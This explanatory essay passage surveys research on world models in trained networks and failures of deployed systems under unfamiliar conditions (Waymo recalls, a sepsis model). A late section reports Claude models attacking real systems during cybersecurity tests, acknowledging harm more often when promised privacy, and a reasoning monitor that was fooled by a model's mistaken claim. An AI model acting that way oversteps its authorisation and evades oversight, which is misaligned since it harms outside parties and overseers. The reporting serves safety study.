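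In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including larger networks such as LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the board's layout and represented it in similar ways. These models also learned it from Othello games, not from general text.

### Why a readable state may not be the one in use

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but not that the network worked out the board. The activations also contain traces of the moves, and a flexible probe might reconstruct the board from those. Charles Jin, a PhD student at MIT, checked for this in a model trained on programs that steer a simulated robot. According to Communications of the ACM, he changed the meanings of the commands and tested whether the probe's readings changed to match. If the probe had been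 working out the robot's position by itself, it should have done about as well with the new meanings as with the real ones. It did worse with the new meanings, which suggests that the model was tracking the robot under the real rules.

A network can also compute a state without using it, like the system in Wu's example that stores a probability but follows a fixed rule. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) found signs of this in 24 chess networks. For each network, they computed which change to the activations would most affect the probe's reading of the board, and which would most affect the predicted move. The two directions were almost at right angles, as one would also expect of two random directions in a 768-dimensional space. Training the networks to output the state of the board as well as the next move hardly improved their play.

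Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board state that can be read from most of these networks has little causal effect on their moves. But their evidence is less direct than editing that board state would be, and it comes only from the final layer. By then, a network may have finished using the board and only have to choose a move. The edits to Othello-GPT also changed earlier layers.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

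Behavioural tests avoid the problem of interpreting activations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each ride is a start, a destination and a list of directions, such as north, northwest and east. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered, and a third from random walks. All three produced valid routes for at least 96% of new trips, and the first found the shortest route 97% of the time.

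A model's ability to predict valid turns is weak evidence that it has learned a map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Connect 4 that has 1,000 rows and seven columns and is played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They therefore used two tests of predictions further ahead. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is valid after one route is valid after the other, so the network should accept the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes that end in different situations and checks whether the network accepts the continuations that are valid after only one of them. A network with a perfect map would score 1 on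 both tests.

They also added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one and let the network continue from there.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid, no detours | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 10% detours | Valid, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
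| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) quotes Vafa describing the 1% condition as closing 1% of the streets. The experiment instead kept every street open and forced a turn with 1% probability at each step. Rides in the shortest-route training data average about 40 tokens, so roughly one ride in three would include a forced turn. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that the network failed on most rides with a forced turn.

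Finally, Vafa, Chen and colleagues drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that passed over other streets like flyovers. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors could not account for the strange streets. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map.

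### An accurate map with the wrong position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the activations of the same random-walk network, from which they could reliably read 99.6% of the intersections. To test whether the network uses this map, they took cases where the taxi was one move from its destination. They subtracted the activation direction for the taxi's current intersection and added the one for another intersection, also next to the destination but requiring a different turn. The network chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of 200 tests. When they added the direction for a random intersection instead, it chose that turn in 8%.

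According to Beckmann and colleagues, the impossible streets appear because the network has a good map but misidentifies its position on it. The representations of more than 4,500 intersections overlap because the network packs them into a small part of its activations. If the signal for the true position is weak, the representation of a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the network then picks a turn that is legal there. The signal weakens in conditions that training rarely covered. In the test that produced these streets, trips began a median of 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training.

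The compression test seems to have measured the same difficulty. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, the activations placed both routes at the correct intersection, yet 94 pairs failed the test. The errors came later, on the long and unusual rides that the test creates.

If this explanation is right, strengthening the signal for the true position should help, and it did. The share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a severe detour test, the success rate rose from 63% to 72%. More than a quarter of those rides still failed, so either this repair is incomplete or the network has other faults.

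This defence applies only to the network trained on random walks. In the two networks trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% and 17% of the intersections. These are the networks that broke down after a few detours, so the original conclusion still holds for them. A network trained only on efficient routes gets little information about how to recover from a wrong turn. The amount of training data may also matter, since the random-walk network had 91 million rides to learn from and the network trained on true shortest routes had 2.9 million.

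Vafa, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. A network trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly when they forced odd moves on it, while one trained on championship games failed at once. Training on skilled behaviour can produce a network that looks more capable but has a worse model of the world.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test what a network learns from a few new examples in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* The way a learner tends to generalize from examples is called its inductive bias. If a network has learned to represent an Othello game by its board position, then new facts it learns about one sequence of moves should carry over to other sequences that lead to the same board.

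Their method, the inductive bias probe, gives each possible board a random label, 0 or 1. It fine-tunes the network on a small set of labelled games, looks at the predictions for other games, and repeats this with many sets of random labels. Two measures summarise the predictions. Write φ(x) for the board that a game x leads to, and m(x) for the fine-tuned network's prediction. Then

R-IB = share of cases with m(x) = m(x′), among pairs where φ(x) = φ(x′),

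D-IB = 1 − share of cases with m(x) = m(x′), among pairs where φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

R-IB is low when the network treats identical boards differently, and D-IB is low when it treats different boards alike. Suppose games a and b reach the same board by different orders of moves, and game c reaches a different board. The network learns from four small datasets.

| Dataset | Correct labels for a, b, c | Predictions for a, b, c |
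|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The predictions for a and b agree in three datasets out of four, so R-IB is 0.75. D-IB compares a with c and b with c, which makes eight comparisons over the four datasets. The predictions agree in five, so D-IB is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. The correct labels would give an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because two boards with random labels match half the time. A network that always predicted 1 would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero, so both measures are needed. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect on both.

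On Othello, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 and 0.62 after learning the game. The same network starting from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this test, learning the game did not make it tend to generalise by board. The networks tended to give the same prediction for different boards that allowed the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi network, where intersections that allow the same turns have similar representations. They argue that this makes the network more robust, because if it confuses two such intersections, its next turn is still legal.

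Other results in the same paper are more favourable. Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict which colour had more discs. It was right 96% of the time if it had first learned Othello and 75% if it had not. The network therefore seems able to use information about the board to learn natural facts about it, even if it doesn't organise arbitrary new facts by board position.

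### Accurate orbits with a wrong force law

The best-known experiment with this method concerns planets. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its path. Isaac Newton explained the path by a force,

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

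Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, even in systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, using a small share of the true forces as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly. A program that searches for formulas, fitted to these predictions, gave a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One law made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

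As a control, they fitted a simple method to the same examples but gave it the true masses, positions and velocities. The search then recovered Newton's law every time, so the examples contained enough information for a learner that already had the right variables.

A possible weakness of the test is that the orbits don't reveal all those variables. When a sun is far heavier than its planet, the planet follows nearly the same path whatever its own mass, so nobody could work out the size of the force from the path alone. The experiment partly allows for this, because the fine-tuning data included two labelled points from each test system. Those points fix the effect of the masses and leave only the distance to vary. The network also failed in a version where both bodies had similar masses.

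### A context of two steps or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the failure came from choices in the training, and they changed three of them. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from data that neighbouring symbols stand for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. The researchers used ordinary numbers instead. Small prediction errors then built up over a long forecast, so they added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for such errors.

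With these two changes, the network predicted well but still did not represent forces precisely. Their remaining change was to limit how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ current + (current − previous) + acceleration · Δt².

Suppose a planet's x-coordinate was 1.00 and is now 1.10. Without any force, it would next be 1.20. If it is 1.18 instead, the force caused the 0.02 difference. A network that receives only the last two positions has to find this correction, while one that receives a hundred can fit a curve through them and extend it.

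Probes gave results that match this reasoning. The table shows R², which is 1 when a probe predicts a quantity perfectly.

| What the probe reads | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer context also made more accurate predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the networks by accuracy alone would therefore favour the one that fits curves. The difference should matter if, for example, a passing body gives the planet a sudden push. Most of the hundred past positions would then belong to the old orbit, while the last two would soon reflect the new one. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues expect the force-based network to generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation.

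Their result shows that a transformer's design doesn't prevent it from representing forces. It is less convincing as evidence that networks discover physics by themselves. The researchers chose a context of two because they already knew that Newton's law needs two positions. Their simulations were also simpler, with one planet and the same sun every time, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The evidence comes from probes, which show that the force can be read from the network but don't show whether the network uses it.

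### Chess games designed to cause errors

Ordinary test games may rarely reach the positions where a network's model is wrong, so Balogh and Jelasity had a program search for them. The program plays White against the network and makes only legal moves. At each turn, it picks the move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. It wins if the network makes an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity call a network sound if no legal sequence of moves can lead it to make an illegal one.

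None of their 24 networks was sound. Those trained on the largest sets of games made legal moves up to 99.98% of the time in ordinary tests. At that rate, a network would make an illegal move in about 1.5% of games with 75 replies. Against the attacking program, the network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in about 39% of games, and the one trained on 10 million random games made one in 97%.

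The apparent advantage of training on human games shrank in unfamiliar positions. The attack on the network trained on human games succeeded 67% of the time when each side began with ten random moves, and 86% when each began with thirty. Strong players reach only a small share of the possible positions, and a network trained on their games can look reliable because its own good moves keep it among those positions.

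Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether a wrong board explained the illegal moves. If it did, the illegal move should usually have been legal on the board the probe read. They tested this with an attack that tries to confuse the probe. For the networks trained on the most games, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves fitted this explanation. The probe could still read a mostly correct board when the network made an illegal move.

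The attack shows that a high rate of legal moves in ordinary games doesn't guarantee a high rate in unusual ones. A single illegal move doesn't show that a network lacks a model of chess, just as a blindfolded player's mistake doesn't show that the player doesn't know the rules. Some failures also occurred because many networks became very unreliable once a game went on longer than any in their training data, and these are weak evidence about whether the networks had learned how the pieces move.

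### Small changes to a conversation

To follow a conversation, a reader also has to keep track of the situation it describes, such as who put what where. Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues tested ten language models on this in *PRAGWORLD* by making small changes to conversations and asking yes-or-no questions about them. In one conversation, a speaker asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and the change turns the reply from "he didn't" to "he did". Other changes swap two objects, alter a quantity, or replace "all" with "some" or "and" with "or".

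Vashistha and colleagues' main measure, robust accuracy, counts a conversation as correct only if the model answers correctly for the original and every altered version. On the hand-written set, GPT-3.5 scored 43%, and the best model, Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini, scored 49%. They conclude that the models' picture of a conversation is brittle.

The other figures only partly support this. GPT-3.5 was right on 71% of the original conversations and 71% of the altered ones, so the changes did not make the questions harder for it. Robust accuracy is low partly because it requires a right answer on every version of a conversation. A model with an independent 71% chance of getting each of five versions right would get all five right only 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did much better than that.

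Accuracy on changes that reverse the right answer is the most relevant measure of tracking. GPT-3.5 scored 72% on these changes, where guessing would give 50%. Some smaller models barely tracked the conversation. Llama-3.2-3B was right on 99% of the questions whose answer was "no" and 17% of those whose answer was "yes", so it must have answered "no" nearly every time.

### How far the results apply to frontier models

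The small networks learn by predicting the next item in a sequence, as language models do in the first stage of their training, and most share their basic design. Tests of these networks show that this training can produce a model of a domain that the network actually uses, but also that a network can make near-perfect predictions without one. Both are serious possibilities for larger models.

The failure rates are much less informative. The taxi network had to infer Manhattan's layout from lists of turns and track its position in its activations. A frontier model has been trained on text that includes street names, directions and the rules of chess. It can also write down the state of a game as it plays, as GPT-6 Astra did in its notes on ARC-AGI-3, which removes at least one way of losing track. The theorems on robust agents don't settle the question either, because they assume an agent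 that is competent across many shifts.

There are a few direct tests of large language models, all on models that newer ones have since replaced. Vafa, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 and seven other models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement. It did much worse on the compression test, which checks whether a model treats equivalent descriptions alike. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3" describe the same arrangement, so any further statement is consistent with both or with neither. GPT-4 often accepted a statement after one description and rejected it after an equivalent one, and scored 0.21 out of 1. Later reasoning models can write out a long calculation before answering, an option GPT-4 did not have, and this could well make the test easy for them.

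Vafa, Chang and colleagues also ran a small version of the orbit experiment on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three reasoning models from 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt described the numbers only as "outcomes". Across five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor, and the formula search did not recover Newton's law from them.

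Newton's law was certainly in these models' training text, so the result doesn't show that they lacked it. Either they failed to recognise that it applied to an unlabelled column of numbers, or they failed to carry out hundreds of calculations accurately. Telling the models that the numbers were forces, and letting them run code, would help separate these explanations. A harder test would simulate planets under an invented law, such as a force that falls with the cube of the distance, to change the rule as base-9 addition does.

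## What deployed systems do in conditions they were not trained for

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher chose the shift, such as fog on a photograph or a new rule for a puzzle. Deployed systems encounter shifts that nobody designed, such as a power cut that darkens traffic lights across a city. Records of these events can reveal failures that no tester thought to look for. But they have no control group, and they rarely show how often the system handled the same condition successfully. Outsiders also usually can't rerun the event with one fact changed, so they can't apply the usual test for tracking.

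A system may fail to detect that conditions are unusual, detect it and stop, or detect it and still do the wrong thing. A better detector would help only in the first case.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes requests remote confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion.

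Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

These cars noticed the problem and stopped. Waymo doesn't say how many requests the cars made, how long they waited or how many got stuck, so we can't calculate a success rate from the 7,000 crossings. About 1% of attempts would have failed if 70 cars had got stuck, and about 9% if 700 had.

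Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and says they worked well in smaller outages. Its remedy was to send the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross more decisively. This is an example of updating from context. A single dark traffic light might be a local fault that requires caution, but a regional outage explains hundreds of them at once.

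### Closed freeway lanes

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means updating their software or restricting where they drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, covers the 3,871 cars that could then use freeways without a driver.

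The report describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones without recognising the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes these entries to a failure to recognise the construction zone, to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both. Waymo doesn't say how many cars had each fault. The faults need different fixes, better perception for a car that misses the cones and a better ranking of risks for one that recognises them but still enters the lane to avoid something else.

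The June update addressed both faults and made cars slow down when the system detected that they might be in a construction zone, which is a sensible response to an uncertain detection. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a new recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. The recall covers 4,488 cars. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the filing's description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, a description that again covers both perception and the choice of action.

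Wilkins also reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, three days before the last three entries. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates those entries to 5 November. If that is right, they happened before the update and are not evidence against it. But 9 November seems more likely, because that date comes from the filing and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places the entries in the previous week.

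California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department told KQED that the cars' driverless freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that the new incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Potter reports that, before lifting the ban, the department wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

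The ban also followed an incident at a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the first traffic break he met as a driver confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. A Waymo car tried to pass, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. The car avoided the police cars, so it presumably detected them as vehicles, but it seems not to have recognised the weaving as a signal to stay back. Each object on the road was familiar and only the arrangement was unusual. Patch-based inspection systems can miss two swapped wires for the same reason.

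### Hazards that the cars had detected

In several other cases, the system clearly noticed the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that, after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road, might slow down but not stop. The fault was in how the cars responded, so a better flood detector wouldn't have fixed it. According to a letter from NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure. These changes keep cars away from floods but don't improve how they respond to one.

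Waymo's cars showed a related fault around school buses. When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, other vehicles have to wait. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on while its signals were still active. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the known violations happened after the update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed.

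Waymo's other November recall concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. Cars stopped for the officer but might not stay stopped. Claims Journal reports that the recall arose from a case in which a car followed an officer's directions, something briefly hid the officer, and a collision occurred.

The theorem on memory helps explain why this is difficult. While something hides the officer, the intersection may look just like one that nobody is directing, so the car needs a record of the earlier signal to keep waiting. A test that scored how well the system recognized officers' gestures in single images would miss the fault. Waymo completed an update for this problem on 6 November, and the records don't yet show how well it works.

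### How these incidents fit with Waymo's crash rates

According to Waymo's figures, as Potter gives them, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers. The recalls don't contradict these figures. The eleven autumn entries into closed lanes caused no collisions, so they wouldn't appear in crash statistics. Human drivers also enter closed lanes sometimes, and we can't tell whether Waymo's cars do it more often without knowing how often humans do.

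But an average over all miles is weak evidence about rare conditions. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance and Waymo's cars have 18. Suppose also that one mile in 1,000 involves a flood, a closed lane or an officer directing traffic, and that human drivers crash as often on those miles as on others. Human drivers would then have 0.1 crashes on those miles. Waymo's cars could crash ten times as often there, which would account for one of their 18 crashes, and still have 82% fewer crashes overall.

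Regulators therefore have a reason to restrict the cars in one setting even if they are much safer overall. The people at risk in a closed lane also differ from those in ordinary traffic, since construction workers may be standing where they expect no cars.

### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Hospitals can check many predictions against later diagnoses, which makes a model's failures easier to count. The best-known case is a model by Epic, an American supplier of medical record software. Hundreds of hospitals used it to estimate patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

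Andrew Wong and colleagues independently tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (about one in eight) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently, which may explain some of the gap between their results, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of new patients alone.

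*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the same university's hospital switched off the sepsis model in April 2020. The coronavirus pandemic had changed the mix of patients and weakened the link between fever and bacterial infection, and the model was raising spurious alerts.

Human oversight caught this decline, which was easy to notice because staff have to deal with every false alarm. Missed cases produce no alert, so to find the 1,709 missed stays, researchers had to go back through the records and establish who had developed sepsis. A hospital that monitors only the number of alerts could notice the 2020 problem but overlook a model that had stopped detecting the disease.

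### Agents that took the real internet for a simulation

Some failures of language-model agents involve belief more directly. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models took harmful actions against real outside systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests before release. According to the prompts, the models were in an exercise without internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected.

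The best-studied case involves Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1% of the evidence that way.

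That comparison somewhat overstates the bias, because the separate copies had not read the prompt. A model with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence to conclude that its surroundings are real. If it starts with a 1% probability that they are real and makes ten independent observations, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the odds are multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability rises to 91%. If the model instead interprets each observation as part of the simulation and counts it as neutral, the probability stays at 1% however many observations it makes. Not updating at all is more extreme than the small updates that some models made in forecasting tests.

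The observations may not have been independent, since one very elaborate simulation would explain them all. That is a possible defence of the model, but other results are difficult to explain as careful reasoning. Anthropic stopped the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to a harmful plan, the model acknowledged this in up to about 88% of answers. Some 180 actions later, the figure had fallen to about 15%, although the model had continued to receive signs that its surroundings were real. The model also acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when assured that its answer would be private, compared with 13% without that assurance.

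Unlike outsiders studying a robotaxi, Anthropic could also change the evidence and run the system again. When it added clearer signs of a real system at one point just before the harmful plan began, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from carrying out the plan by its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

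So the models partly failed to update their beliefs and partly failed to act on the updates they made. Anthropic now attributes their attacks on real targets to biased reasoning and recklessness. It has withdrawn its first suggestion, that the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated.

The other cases show the same difference between noticing and acting. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It eventually recognised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the exercise allowed it to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

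Anthropic tested monitors on the records, with mixed results. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken claim that everything was simulated. A monitor that relies on a system's own account of its situation can repeat the system's mistake. Alarms for test-time adaptation can fail in a similar way when they rely on the adapted model's confidence.

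Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, an unusually thorough search for a field record, and found no further cases of similar severity. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents, so a small number of known failures may reflect a limited search.

Newer models behave better, though not reliably. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, they always wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear what they would have done on the real internet. Recent models often suspect that they are in a test, and they can mistake a real setting for a test or a test for a real setting.

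### What fallbacks cost

A system that notices an unfamiliar condition still needs a safe response. Stopping is often the best choice for a single robotaxi, and one stationary car with flashing lights is a minor nuisance. But when many cars stop at once, they can block streets that emergency vehicles need. Stopping is also less safe on a freeway, where other drivers don't expect it.

Asking a person for help works well only while requests are rare. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 1,200 an hour. At 600 requests an hour, few cars wait long. If a power cut raises the number to 3,000 an hour, the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour. After ten minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and the next car will wait 15 minutes. With twice the staff from the start, that wait would be two and a half minutes, but the backlog would still be growing,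 and on a normal day most of the workers would have nothing to do.

The requests pile up because they have a common cause. When cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a fallen branch or a double-parked van, the total stays fairly steady from hour to hour, and a company can plan for it. A power cut affects every car in the area at once, so a company that staffs for average demand will have too few staff when the cars most need help.

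The operator can lower demand by making the cars request help less often, as Waymo did after the power cut. As with raising a detector's threshold, some of the requests this removes might have prevented a mistake. After the construction-zone incidents, Waymo instead expanded remote assistance for cars that enter such zones. Both changes make sense because a car can follow the simple rule for a four-way stop by itself, but no such rule covers a lane full of workers and equipment.

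Handing over control requires someone who is ready to take it. A robotaxi has no driver, so during the power cut the work fell to police, who directed traffic, and to Waymo, which brought its cars back to their depots in waves. In a hospital, the nurse or doctor who receives an alert already has other patients. At the rate Wong and colleagues measured, staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. An outbreak that raises many patients' scores would add to that work when the wards are fullest.

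An operator can also withdraw the system from conditions it handles badly, as Waymo did with floods and freeways. This avoids the backlog, but riders lose every freeway trip, including the great majority that would have gone well. It also requires someone to recognise the dangerous condition in advance, so it doesn't help with a power cut that no one predicted.

A software agent may cause almost no disruption by stopping, since it doesn't block traffic as a stopped car can. But it needs a way to stop. In the incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Instructions to stay within bounds can also lose their effect quickly. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope just before a harmful step, Claude Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns, but it stopped in only 40% when it had taken three further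 turns since the reminder.
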